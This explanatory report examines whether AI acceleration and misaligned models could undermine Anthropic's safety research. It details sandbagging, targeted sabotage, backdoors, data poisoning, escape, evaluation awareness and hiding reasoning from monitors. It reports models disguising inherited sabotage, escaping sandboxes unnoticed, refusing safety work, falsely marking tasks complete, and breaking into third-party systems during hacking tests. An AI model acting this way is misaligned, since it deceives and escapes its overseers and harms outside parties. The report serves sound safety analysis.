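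Anthropic was close to the threshold well before November. In the public version of its August Risk Report, it wrote that AI had sped up its work a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and it thought this was more likely too high than too low, but it considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the leading indicators implied 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold.

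It makes little practical difference whether 1.97 is called "not yet" two or roughly two, especially with such wide margins of error. The phrase "may imminently meet" is defensible because nobody has shown that Anthropic met both conditions. But an investor would be wise to take it to mean about now rather than next year.

Cotra also argues that a doubling of overall progress requires a much larger speed-up in the researchers' own work. The calculation has three steps:

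1. Models improve because developers use more computing power and because researchers find ways to get more out of it. If computing power grows no faster than before, the researchers' discoveries have to supply all of the extra progress. Suppose that each source used to contribute one unit a year, making two in total. To reach four units while computing still supplies one, discoveries must supply three. Cotra puts the necessary speed-up in discoveries at two to three times, allowing for uncertainty about AI's share.
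2. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and computing matter equally, so that discoveries grow with the square root of labour. A speed-up of two to three times in discoveries then requires four to nine times as much labour.
3. Researchers find the easy improvements first. To keep up the faster pace, AI has to help them more and more, which brings Cotra's estimate for today to about ten times.

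This is close to the 12 times that Anthropic's staff reported, although that figure comes from an emoji poll, which is weak evidence. The estimate depends most on the second step. If labour mattered twice as much as computing, researchers would need to work only about three to five times faster. Cotra calls the result very uncertain, but even at the lower figures, people at Anthropic would have to judge research results that arrive several times faster than they used to.

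### Safety research

The published figures do not separate safety research from the rest. The 80% covers the company's code in general, the March poll covered its research teams together, and the 26% is a share of all AI research and development. METR measured how quickly models were improving at tasks with clear answers, which is progress in capability. If the pace of that progress doubles while safety research speeds up less, Anthropic has less time to find problems in each new model.

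The best public example of models doing safety research is an April 2026 experiment in which Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents the open problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. People may face the same difficulty when models become more capable than humans. To score the agents' work, Anthropic measured how well the weak model performed by itself and how well the strong model performed after training on correct answers. The agents' goal was to close as much of the gap between the two results as possible without giving the strong model those answers.

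Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97% over 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing power. They proposed the ideas, designed every experiment and shared their findings with one another. The comparison favours the agents because they had more working time: two people working ordinary hours would put in about 80 hours in a week. The method also didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells. Still, $18,000 is cheap for such a result, and a company that could repeat it would have good reason to give agents more of its safety work.

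In this experiment, people still chose the problem and decided how to score the answers. The scoring let them recognise success without following everything the agents had done. Much safety research has no such score. For example, a researcher who asks whether a model is hiding something usually has no correct answers to check the results against, and so has to trust the methods and whoever carried them out.

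## How a misaligned model could damage safety research

Anthropic has tried to list the ways in which a misaligned model could lead to a catastrophe. Anthropic (2025) published an early version of the list in a pilot risk report, and the August 2026 Risk Report has eight entries, which the company calls pathways. In its review of a report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) quotes Anthropic's definition of them as "intermediate unwanted outcomes". A pathway is therefore a step towards a catastrophe, such as a spoiled safety study, and not the catastrophe itself. Anthropic lists these eight:

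1. **Broad sandbagging on safety work.** A model deliberately does worse than it could across much of a company's safety research.
2. **Targeted undermining of safety work.** A model damages one particular study or project.
3. **Backdoors in code.** A model leaves a hidden weakness in software that a later misaligned model could use.
4. **Poisoned training data.** A model corrupts the material from which later models learn.
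5. **Escape.** A model copies itself to outside computers and runs there beyond the company's control.
6. **Rogue operation inside the company.** A model keeps running on the company's own systems without supervision.
7. **Undermining research at other AI developers.** A model does similar damage at another company with large resources.
8. **Undermining government decisions.** A model distorts what a major government decides.

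Anthropic called the second pathway "targeted sabotage" in February 2026 but had renamed it "targeted undermining" by April. A model can undermine a study without meaning to, so the newer name better fits the company's definition of the threat, which includes harm that is only a side effect of what a model was doing.

### Four kinds of damage

Broad sandbagging causes harm through many small shortfalls. Suppose a company asks a model to improve 200 safety tests, and the model makes each one slightly better when it could have made it much better. A researcher who checks any of the tests will find a real improvement. But if the same model does its best work when making its successor more capable, the tests will fall behind the models they are meant to test. The loss is hard to measure because nobody knows how good the tests could have been. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its monitoring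 of Claude Mythos 5.1 had found no sandbagging.

A model that targets particular studies needs to do much less bad work. A company may run hundreds of studies on a new model, but its decision to release the model may depend on only a few of them. In a crude example from an Anthropic experiment, an overtly sabotaging model was asked to fix a memory leak that kept crashing a safety monitor. It left the leak alone and disabled all of the monitor's misalignment detection. A disabled monitor raises no alarms, so it can look the same as a working monitor when every model behaves well. The records of the model's actions made this sabotage obvious, and Anthropic listed the focus on overt sabotage as the experiment's main limitation.

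A flaw in code can outlast the model that wrote it. A backdoor can lead to catastrophe only if a later model is also misaligned, finds the backdoor and uses it, so more has to go wrong than with a spoiled study. But flaws in research software can do harm even if nobody exploits them. If a program that counts failed safety tests skips some of the failures, every study that relies on it will make models look safer than they are.

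Corrupted training data affects the next model more directly, because that model learns from it. This matters at Anthropic because, as Axios reported, its staff use its strongest models heavily to generate data.

### A false pass from start to finish

A hypothetical case shows how these kinds of damage can combine. A company is about to release Model B and has its current model, Model A, test whether Model B cheats at bookkeeping. Model B receives 1,000 sets of accounts that don't balance. It should report each discrepancy, but it could cheat by inventing an entry that makes the numbers add up. The company will hold Model B back if it cheats in more than 1% of cases.

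Model B cheats in 30 cases, or 3%. Model A should count all of them, but its training rewarded tidy reports, so it tends to settle doubtful cases in favour of a clean result. It accepts 26 of the invented entries because Model B gave plausible explanations for them. It reports four cases of cheating, or 0.4%, and recommends release.

A researcher reads the summary and opens ten of the 1,000 records at random. The chance that none of the ten contains an invented entry is about 74%. The researcher sees nothing wrong and approves the release.

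The company then sells Model B to customers and uses it to train Model C. Model B writes practice problems and marks the answers, giving full marks whenever the books balance, even if Model C has made up an entry to balance them. Model C therefore learns to cheat more often than Model B did. When Model B runs the bookkeeping test on Model C, it accepts Model C's explanations, just as Model A had accepted Model B's, so Model C passes too.

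Months later, an accountant at one of the customers notices payments to a supplier that doesn't exist. By then Model B is keeping the books of thousands of firms. The company has to correct Model B, retrain Model C and work out which other safety results depended on marking by Model A or Model B, neither of which it can use to redo the work.

Before relying on Model A's marking, the company should have tested it on 50 sets of accounts with entries it knew were false. It would have seen early on that Model A was letting most of them through, and could have stopped the problem then.

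### Sabotage and careless work

Even if Model A had been deliberately protecting Model B, rather than acting out of a bad habit, the company would have received the same report, with the same 0.4% figure, and made the same decision.

Whether the model was careless or deliberate matters more after the damage is discovered. A company may be able to correct a careless model with clearer instructions or better training, but if a model sabotaged one study on purpose, the company has reason to distrust all of the model's other work. A model that sabotages research can also target the most important studies, while a careless one makes mistakes in unimportant studies too, so people have more chances to notice the problem.

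Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, they set aside deliberate sabotage and argue that agents with no hidden aims could still produce safety assessments that are convincing but catastrophically wrong.

Part of their argument is that training leaves a model with the mistakes that are hardest for a reviewer to catch. Developers train models partly on human approval, which discourages the mistakes people notice but not the ones they miss. Models also make mistakes that a person wouldn't. For example, an agent might give a test file a name that reveals its purpose to the model taking the test. A reviewer might not think to check the name, because a human researcher would be unlikely to make that mistake.

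Current models sometimes overstate their work. Bowkis and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on impossible coding tasks in 45% of cases, and OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed a task in 29% of samples. Impossible tasks are an extreme test, since a model cannot succeed at them honestly. But safety researchers often don't know in advance whether a problem has a solution, so an agent that tends to claim success instead of reporting failure is poorly suited to the work.

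Human researchers also make mistakes and oversell their results, so the important question is whether AI work contains more errors than human work after both have gone through review. Bowkis and colleagues give good reasons to think it could, but they haven't measured this, and they acknowledge that many of the errors current models make are relatively easy to catch.

### Why research is more exposed than ordinary code

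If a model writes a faulty program for sorting invoices, somebody will probably find out soon, because the program will crash or a clerk will complain that the invoices are in the wrong order. Mistakes in research on making models more capable are usually found soon too, because a researcher can train a model, look at its test scores, change something and try again.

Safety researchers want to know whether a model would do serious harm if it had the chance, but they can't safely give it that chance. They have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests, staged emergencies and experiments on weaker models, and then judge how much these reveal about the real situation. Bowkis and colleagues call this a "hard-to-supervise fuzzy task", meaning one that has no clear standard of success and that people judge in systematically flawed ways.

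Other sciences have had time to correct bad judgement. Most physicists in the 19th century believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether. They gave up the idea after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's special theory of relativity in 1905. Being wrong for decades did no serious damage, but an AI company that is wrong about the safety of a powerful model may find out only when the model does harm.

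Additional studies provide less assurance if they share a weakness. Suppose a company has ten studies, each with an even chance of missing a dangerous model. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is one in 1,024. If all ten rely on the same assumption, and so succeed or fail together, the chance is one in two. For studies by copies of one model, the chance is likely to be somewhere in between, because the copies had the same training and may share blind spots. The company could therefore be far too confident in the combined results even if each study is sound on its own terms.

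Some safety research is much easier to check. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), AI agents tried to train common faults, such as deception and flattery, out of other models. Public tests already existed for many of these faults, so nobody had to rely on the agents' own assessment. The agents' best methods outperformed ideas from 28 human researchers, who averaged two and a half years' experience in AI safety and each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The team running the study detected cheating in 2.4% of cases and excluded those cases.

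A fixed test makes it harder for an agent to pass off bad work as good, although someone still has to decide what a good score means. Anthropic cautioned that such evaluations are "only proxies for real-world misalignment" and that the training may have damaged abilities the company did not measure. It also did not check whether the improvements would last through extensive further training on other tasks. It would be reasonable to first give agents work that a fixed test can score, while people keep deciding whether a model is safe enough to release.

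### From one generation to the next

One plan for making very powerful AI safe depends on passing trust from each model to the next. People first become confident that today's model has no hidden aims. It then helps them test a slightly stronger model, which helps them test the one after it. Bowkis and colleagues describe how the models take over more of the research at each stage. The hope is that no step will be too large for the current model to manage. But if people wrongly trust any of these models, every later step rests on that mistake.

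Whether flaws multiply from one model generation to the next depends on how many each model adds to those it inherits and how many the company removes. Suppose that, without any checks, flaws would double with each new model. If the company finds and removes 60% of them each time, the next model has 0.8 times as many as the last, and the problem shrinks. If it removes only 40%, the next model has 1.2 times as many, and after five generations there are about two and a half times as many as at the start. Real flaws differ in seriousness and are hard to count, but the example shows that the share reviewers catch could determine whether the problem grows or shrinks.

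Scoring methods can also pass on flaws. People chose how to score the Claude agents' work on supervising stronger models, but agents may later design the scoring methods themselves. A flaw in a method would then affect every project that uses it, and agents trying to get the highest score may exploit the flaw even if no one intended it.

Training data can carry traits that a reader would not notice. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, the AI researcher Owain Evans discussed "subliminal learning", in which one model picks up a trait from another model's output even though the output seems unrelated to it. Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic showed in October 2026 that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned. Reading the data, or having a model read it, is therefore not enough to show that it is harmless.

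### Experiments on sabotage

Evans also described an Anthropic experiment that MacDiarmid and colleagues published in November 2025. Anthropic trained a model in a way that led it to cheat on coding tasks, and the cheating developed into broader misalignment. When researchers had the model help with safety research in a real codebase, it tried to sabotage the work.

This is the most direct evidence that training can produce a model that damages safety research. It is also evidence that the cause can be as ordinary as cheating on programming exercises. But the model in the experiment had learned to cheat, so the result doesn't show how often the models Anthropic sells or uses would damage safety research.

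*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested models closer to the ones people use: Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5. Each model played a research assistant inside an AI company, while another model simulated the user's messages and the results of the assistant's tool use.

The researchers built each scenario by varying four things:

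- the purpose of the research, such as making a model less inclined to preserve itself or improving its mathematics;
- the task, such as writing training data, summarising experiments or choosing a monitor;
- whether the research would change the assistant itself or a different model;
- whether the assistant worked with a user or alone.

They could then see whether a model behaved worse when, for example, the research could lead to its replacement. Every task gave the assistant a chance to do worse work than it was capable of.

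The researchers found no confirmed sabotage by any of the four models. An automated grader flagged a small number of cases, but people reviewed a sample and judged every case in it to be a false alarm. The evidence is weaker for GPT-5 because the researchers could not read its full reasoning, unlike that of the Claude models.

The researchers found that Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 often declined to help with safety research, especially research that would reduce a model's autonomy. The models sometimes objected that a model should not take part in its own training. In the researchers' everyday work, Sonnet 4.5 also refused to help format text describing the test scenarios.

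A refusal delays research, but the researcher can see it and give the task to someone else. Refusals are more of a problem when models work alone. In those scenarios, the two models frequently marked tasks as complete without attempting them. A company that counted completed tasks without checking them might mistake a refusal for finished work.

UK AISI's later and larger study, *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, tested four newer models, including Claude Mythos Preview, in 297 scenarios. None sabotaged the research unprompted. Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 also almost never refused to help, which removes an obstacle to using them for safety work.

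A second test started with sabotage already under way. AISI used a separate model to produce realistic records of an assistant sabotaging a task. AISI then cut the records off at various points and gave them to the tested model as its own earlier work. The tested model could correct the damage or continue the sabotage. When a model continued, AISI compared its reasoning with what it told the user to see whether it presented the sabotage as harmless.

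| Model | Continued the sabotage | Reasoned about sabotage but presented the work as harmless |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7% | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4% | 5–8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3% | 5–8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | No cases |

The last column covers only cases in which a model continued the sabotage and the earlier record included reasoning about it. UK AISI does not know why Mythos Preview was so much more likely to disguise what it was doing.

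The researchers had started the sabotage for Mythos Preview, so these results do not mean that it would sabotage 7% of the safety research it worked on. The situation is artificial, but it could arise in practice when one agent takes over another's unfinished task, especially where agents assign work to each other. A model that continues the sabotage it inherits would let one bad agent do more damage. Opus 4.7's result is encouraging because it suggests that a capable model does not have to behave this way.

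### How far staged tests can be trusted

Staged tests can show that a model is capable of sabotage, and they let researchers change one circumstance at a time to see what provokes it. Like the staged blackmail, they are a poor guide to how often sabotage would happen in ordinary use. Anthropic (2026) ran simulations in the summer of 2026 on models from six developers and described the results as what it finds when "we actively look for substantial agentic misalignment".

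Even if AISI's 297 scenarios were random samples of a model's work, with one attempt at each, finding no sabotage would still be compatible with a true rate of up to about 1%. A rate of one in 10,000 would almost certainly be missed in such a test, but would produce about 100 cases in a million tasks. The scenarios are also not a random sample, because AISI chose the research topics and methods, and a model might behave differently on other topics or methods.

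Models may also behave better because they suspect they are being tested. Souly and colleagues tried to prevent this by copying Claude Code's tools and pattern of messages. On ordinary programming tasks, even the best model at telling the simulation from real use was right only 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Models found this much easier in the sabotage scenarios. Sonnet 4.5 mentioned unprompted that it might be in a test in 36.3% of cases when it reasoned before acting, and the early Opus 4.5 did so in 17.1%.

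Better imitation may not solve this, because the tasks themselves also make models suspicious. Few users ask a model to weaken its successor's instinct for self-preservation, so a model has good reason to be suspicious of such a request. Souly and colleagues point out that this suspicion would matter less if a company gave its models the same tasks in real work, since the models would be just as suspicious there as in the test. As Anthropic gives its models more safety research, the test scenarios will become more like their normal work.

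That would not help with a model that sabotages research only when it is highly confident that nobody will catch it, since such a model could pass all 297 scenarios. AISI's results are good evidence that the tested models do not sabotage safety research at every opportunity, but they provide little evidence about rare or carefully chosen sabotage. They also don't cover Mythos 5 or Model 2, which are more capable.

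## Whether Anthropic would notice

AISI tested a handful of models for one kind of misbehaviour. Anthropic argued more broadly in its August 2026 Risk Report that neither Mythos 5 nor Model 2 was likely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment. Much of that argument depends on the company's ability to notice misaligned behaviour, so it also bears on whether Anthropic would notice a model damaging its safety research.

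### The argument that the risk is low

Anthropic divides misalignment into three kinds. Known misalignment is what the company has seen or has good reason to expect, such as a model cheating on a coding task. Unknown pervasive misalignment affects a model's behaviour in a wide range of situations, for example by leading it to deceive nearly everyone. Unknown context-dependent misalignment appears only in conditions narrow enough for tests to miss. An example would be a model that deceived people only when summarising research on its own replacement.

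For each kind, Anthropic multiplies three factors: the probability that the misalignment occurs, the harm to expect if it does, and the share of that harm that safeguards would fail to prevent. The total risk is the sum of the three results. Anthropic judges the factors in words instead of numbers:

| Kind of misalignment | Probability | Expected harm | Share not prevented |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
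| Known | High | Low | Low |
| Unknown, context-dependent | Low when combined with harm | Low when combined with probability | Low |
| Unknown, pervasive | Very low | No separate estimate | Somewhat low |

Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, calls this formula an accounting identity. It is true by definition, so the accuracy of the conclusion depends entirely on the estimates.

Anthropic gives known misalignment a high probability because it has seen many examples. It considers the expected harm low because the models seemed to be trying too hard to complete their tasks, not working towards some goal of their own. But it cautioned that deliberately poor work is hard to detect, and that it had not yet reviewed the records of an incident in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during AISI's testing.

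Anthropic gave four reasons to doubt pervasive misalignment. It had seen no sign of it in earlier models, which it trained in similar ways. When it deliberately trained models to be misaligned, their bad behaviour was easy to spot. It thought such behaviour was very unlikely to appear in use without first appearing in training. It also expected its alignment assessment, the tests it uses to judge whether a model is misaligned, to find evidence of the problem.

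The same arguments are weaker for context-dependent misalignment, because a tendency that rarely appears leaves fewer signs. Anthropic therefore adds that a model would have to get many things right to cause a catastrophe by any of the eight pathways, and that current models aren't capable enough. Mowshowitz found this part of the case weak and thought it rested mostly on the company's experience so far.

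Mowshowitz also questions the distinction, because a model might be misaligned only when it is confident nobody is testing it. This would count as context-dependent misalignment, but it could affect most of the model's real work.

Anthropic argues that a model would probably need to misbehave many times to do catastrophic harm. Some of those attempts would happen where the company monitors its models, and it would detect at least one and step in. If monitoring caught a random 10% of bad actions, a model that needed to take 50 such actions would have about a 0.5% chance of avoiding detection every time. But if the model can tell where it isn't monitored, detection is no longer random and the model's chances may be far better.

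Anthropic excludes broad sandbagging from this argument. A model that does slightly worse work across hundreds of safety studies may never take an action that a monitor would flag. Anthropic instead argues that sandbagging is unlikely to cause a catastrophe by itself and might still be caught. Mowshowitz agrees that deliberate sandbagging would probably be discovered over time, but doubts that poor work caused by something like a lack of motivation would be.

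A low risk of catastrophe is therefore compatible with a fair chance of damaged research, which is what Anthropic warned investors about.

### The evidence behind it

Most of Anthropic's other claims depend on its claim that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and Anthropic acknowledged that many of them would fail if this one were false. An absence of signs of misbehavior is good evidence that a model is behaving well if the model can't misbehave without leaving signs, but weak evidence otherwise.

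To misbehave unnoticed, a model might need to work out a plan without writing it down, or leave the plan out of its written reasoning. It might also disguise its actions, or misbehave only when it would probably escape notice. Anthropic judged that its models were poor at all of these. The models had low success rates when Anthropic gave them a hidden side task to complete alongside their ordinary work.

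The alignment assessment provides a second kind of evidence. It included about 2,900 sessions of probing for bad behaviour and 86 scenarios drawn from Anthropic's internal work. The scenarios are more useful for judging the danger to safety research because they resemble the work that the models could damage.

Anthropic cannot complete all of this before its staff start using a model. Its short review of Model 2 before internal use consisted mostly of discussions among the people responsible, and most of the evidence came from earlier versions of the model. As a precaution, Anthropic first allowed only limited use, in places with better controls. Mowshowitz welcomed the review but suggested that the main review should perhaps come before widespread internal use, since that use may pose the greatest danger.

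In day-to-day use, Anthropic combines monitoring, code review and sandboxes because it does not expect any one of them to stop everything. Claude models do the first rounds of monitoring and pass the most worrying cases to people, who review about 50 a week.

AISI explains in *Technical primer* (2026) that many methods of monitoring AI are new and have poorly understood limits. A METR researcher who spent weeks inside Anthropic testing its monitoring software concluded that current models would find the software very hard to fool, largely because their written reasoning would reveal the attempt. That conclusion therefore depends on models continuing to write down their plans.

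More recent models may be less reliable in this respect. Anthropic reported in September that Mythos 5.1 was among the most capable models it had tested at controlling what appears in its reasoning and at completing covert side tasks. Anthropic found no sandbagging or evasion of oversight in actual use, but the better a model is at hiding such behaviour, the weaker that finding is as evidence that none occurred.

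Outside tests support this. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) measured how hard a mathematics problem a model could solve without writing out any steps. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the best earlier model could only solve ones that would take the student about six. Recent models were also better at leaving a specified topic out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI did not measure how often models do this without being told to.

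AISI also asked models to break out of simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of the runs in which it tried. Earlier models had succeeded in less than 15%. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of its runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly every escape that required the most complicated actions.

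Anthropic's August claim concerned older models and monitors that can also read reasoning, so these results do not refute it, but they suggest that it will not hold for long. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), the technical report behind AISI's findings, reported that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor were weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

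### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic called the risk from misalignment "very low" in February 2026. In April, after developing Mythos Preview, it kept the rating but said the risk was higher than for previous models. It had also found mistakes of its own, which it did not think were dangerous with a model of that ability, but it conceded that they reflected "a standard of rigor that would be insufficient for more capable future models".

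In August the company raised the rating to "low", citing the summer's cybersecurity incidents, as Axios reported. Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported "very low" but chose the higher rating because it had become less certain of them. This was sensible because the incidents, though not catastrophic, gave the company a reason to trust its own judgement less.

The rating was still "low" for Mythos 5.2 in November, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

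The change from "very low" to "low" is hard to interpret because neither term seems to have a strict definition. Mowshowitz also noticed an inconsistency in the August report. Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment that a person or another model might deliberately engineer as "low", so the overall risk, which includes this one, could not have been "very low". Mowshowitz would have been inclined to call it "medium".

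### Models that suspect a test

AISI ran an alignment evaluation on a version of Mythos 5.2 before its release. In 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in an evaluation.

A model can consider a possibility without believing it, and a cautious model might have the same thought during real work. The figure also doesn't show that suspicion made the model behave better. But AISI found that models sometimes act differently depending on whether anyone is monitoring them, so researchers can't assume that suspicion has no effect.

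A hypothetical example shows how much this could matter. Suppose that a model recognises 96% of tests and always behaves well in them, but misbehaves in 1% of the situations it takes to be real. If researchers run 1,000 tests, the model takes 40 of them to be real. There is a 67% chance that it behaves well in all 40, so the researchers would probably see no misbehaviour. If the model then carried out a million real tasks and took them all to be real, it would misbehave in about 10,000 of them.

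Anthropic has deliberately produced something similar by training an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to seek high scores by any means. Given coding tasks that it could not complete honestly, the model cheated often. When Anthropic described the same tasks as a test for cheating, the model cheated significantly less, and it often reasoned that the test rewarded not cheating. The description made no significant difference to the version without the extra training. The extra training therefore made the model cheat more and also made it better at passing a test for cheating, at least when it knew what the test was for.

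In two other tests, however, telling the model that it was being tested for cheating did not stop it. Anthropic had also trained the model specifically to behave this way, so the experiment cannot show that the company's commercial models do the same.

Anthropic said in August that evaluation awareness only partly undermines its alignment assessment, which it had tested for this weakness. But it listed as one of the report's limitations that awareness might be more common than it believed. Mowshowitz thinks awareness could undermine the assessment a good deal, and much more if the model is dangerously misaligned. Such a model would have the most to gain from behaving well in a test, so its results would be the least reliable.

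However, models that are good at recognising tests still fail some of them. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) describe leading models that sabotaged code and helped with fraud in staged situations. Passing a test is weaker evidence when a model can recognise it, but failing remains useful evidence, because a model that behaves badly when it may be under observation is unlikely to behave better when it is not.

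Mythos 5.2 shows why a passed safety test is hard to interpret. According to Help Net Security, Anthropic tested whether the model would use files or login details from outside a deliberately weakened sandbox. It did so in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. But it also voiced suspicion that it was being tested more often than other recent Claude models did, which Anthropic said makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict. Some of the improvement is probably real, but nobody outside the company can say how much, and Anthropic may not know either.

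### Models that check models

Anthropic relies on Claude throughout the process of deciding whether Claude is safe. Claude monitors agents, judges tests, and reviewed the August risk assessment. The reasoning becomes circular if Anthropic trusts one model because it passed tests that a similar model helped run, and trusts the similar model for the same reason.

The results still have some value. Some of the monitors are older Claude models, so they may not share a fault that first appeared in the newest one, though they could share one that goes back several generations. Anthropic reported that when Claude searched 9.2 million records for cases of models reaching outside systems, it found all four known incidents again. This is a useful check, but it only shows that Claude can recognise the kind of incident that people had already found. Claude also questioned Anthropic's methods in its review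 of the risk assessment, raising the concern that the company's training might teach models to do well on the alignment assessment without making them safer.

The more serious difficulty is that several reassuring estimates could be wrong for the same reason. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company estimates three chances at 10% each:

- that a model has a dangerous hidden tendency;
- that the tendency would lead to serious damage if nothing stopped it;
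- that the safeguards would fail to stop it.

If the three are independent and the estimates are sound, the chance of serious damage is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or one in 1,000.

Suppose there is also a 5% chance of a single hidden failure that defeats all three, such as the model being able to hide its behaviour from the tests, the researchers who estimate the harm and the monitors. For simplicity, assume that this failure makes serious damage certain. The overall chance of serious damage is then (0.95 × 0.001) + (0.05 × 1), which is about 0.051, or roughly one in 20. That is about 51 times the first answer.

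In this example, adding more of the same safeguards hardly helps. If the company makes its safeguards ten times better, the third chance falls from 10% to 1% and the first answer falls to one in 10,000, but the second answer falls only from 0.051 to 0.050. Halving the chance of the shared failure instead would lower the second answer to about 0.026. The company would gain more from looking for a check that could succeed when the others fail than from running another thousand tests of the same kind.

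Many of Anthropic's estimates are vulnerable to this problem because they depend on the claim about covert capabilities. A model with strong covert capabilities could pass the alignment assessment, leave no trace in earlier monitoring and avoid the safeguards. Mowshowitz therefore disputes Anthropic's view that safeguards would be somewhat likely to limit the harm from unknown pervasive misalignment. He argues that if the company has failed to notice that a model is misaligned in most situations, its understanding must already be badly wrong, and there is little reason to expect its safeguards to work as planned.

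### Failures that nobody noticed

Anthropic's record over the past year gives some idea of how quickly it notices problems that no one is trying to hide. A letter from the office of US Representative Casar notes that, by Anthropic's account at the time, its earliest cybersecurity incident went undetected for about three months. The company began reviewing its records on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. The letter adds that nothing in Anthropic's response suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

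The first search missed some of the relevant records. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, which had happened about seven months earlier, in January.

Another safeguard had been off for longer. The Next Web reported that from May 2025 to April 2026, the filters meant to stop Claude from helping anyone build a biological weapon did not run on a set of contractors' conversations. Anthropic acknowledged that the gap made it more likely that there were other problems it didn't know about.

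These were mostly failures of setup and supervision, and none involved a model deceiving its monitors. That makes them more worrying in one respect, because a wrongly configured connection or a missing filter should be easier to find than a subtly weakened safety study. But Anthropic had not been looking for these particular faults, and its later search covered roughly 481 million records. It would probably notice a similar incident sooner today, but it has no comparable way to search for research that is merely worse than it should have been.

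### What outside evaluators could add

METR has questioned the method behind Anthropic's risk reports several times. In March, METR (2026) reviewed the report on Claude Opus 4.6 and was concerned that evaluation awareness weakened the alignment assessment. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion, in the separate February Risk Report, that the risk from automated research was very low. In October, Mowshowitz (2026) devoted a section of *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* to METR's questions about the method.

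By then METR had reviewed the August argument about misalignment. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes the work as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. METR could examine whether the conclusions followed from the evidence, but not whether the evidence was complete. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither. Its comments on the draft led to minor changes but did not alter any of METR's conclusions.

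Anthropic has since promised evaluators much more access. Its agreement with METR for investigating the cybersecurity incidents lets METR see records from outside the period of the incidents and talk to employees, who may share confidential information. The agreement runs for eight weeks, and the two sides can extend it. More broadly, Anthropic plans to have evaluators from several organisations work inside the company.

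Access to private information can change what a reviewer concludes. For its high-access review of the section on automated research, METR saw a private version of the Risk Report and a large amount of other unpublished data. From these, it learned that Anthropic's estimate of its own acceleration was much closer to the warning threshold than the public wording suggested.

Preparing records for an outsider can also help a company find its own mistakes. Anthropic discovered the fourth cybersecurity incident while gathering records to send to METR.

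Evaluators inside the company could test whether Anthropic notices damaged research, rather than ask for its opinion. For example, they could secretly put 20 spoiled studies among several hundred ordinary ones and count how many the usual checks catch. They could also have people, or a model from another developer, repeat some of the work that Claude had checked, so that a fault shared by Claude models would be less likely to affect both results. Evaluators who work at several companies could compare their methods. METR made a start on this in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment of the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally.

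The arrangement would not remove every conflict of interest. Anthropic decides which evaluators to admit, and the terms of METR's recent work allow the company to redact anything not already public. METR is allowed to disclose that material was redacted and whether its absence affected the findings. The trust that elects most of Anthropic's board can request an outside review of the Risk Report, but had not done so for the August edition. Evaluators may also reintroduce the circularity by using Claude to work through the volume of material, as METR did for much of its data analysis in the autumn.

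## When models entered systems they were not meant to enter

In the first seven months of 2026, four Claude models broke into real computer systems while Anthropic was testing how well they could hack. The S-1's warning of unauthorised access is based on these incidents, which also led Anthropic to raise its rating of the risk from misalignment.

### The tests

Each model was doing a capture-the-flag exercise, which human security experts also use for practice. It received a made-up scenario and had to break into a target machine to find a hidden piece of information, the flag. Irregular, a company that builds and helps run such tests, supplied the environments.

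The prompts told the models that they were in a simulation and had no internet access. But Anthropic had misunderstood its arrangement with Irregular, and the environments had a live connection, according to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The prompts also set no limits on where a model could look for the flag. Anthropic had left off the safeguards that normally stop people from hacking with Claude because it wanted to measure what the models could do without them.

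### Four intrusions

The earliest known case, in January, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The model accidentally made its own target unreachable and could no longer complete the exercise. It tried to end the task, but a fault in Anthropic's test software stopped the command from working. It tried to give up seven more times. Meanwhile, it found a machine belonging to an unrelated third party, gained administrator access and collected more login details. It also read one person's personal information and changed the system's settings to make it easier to enter. The run ended only when the model reached its text limit. Anthropic is less worried about this case than about the other three, largely because the model kept trying to stop.

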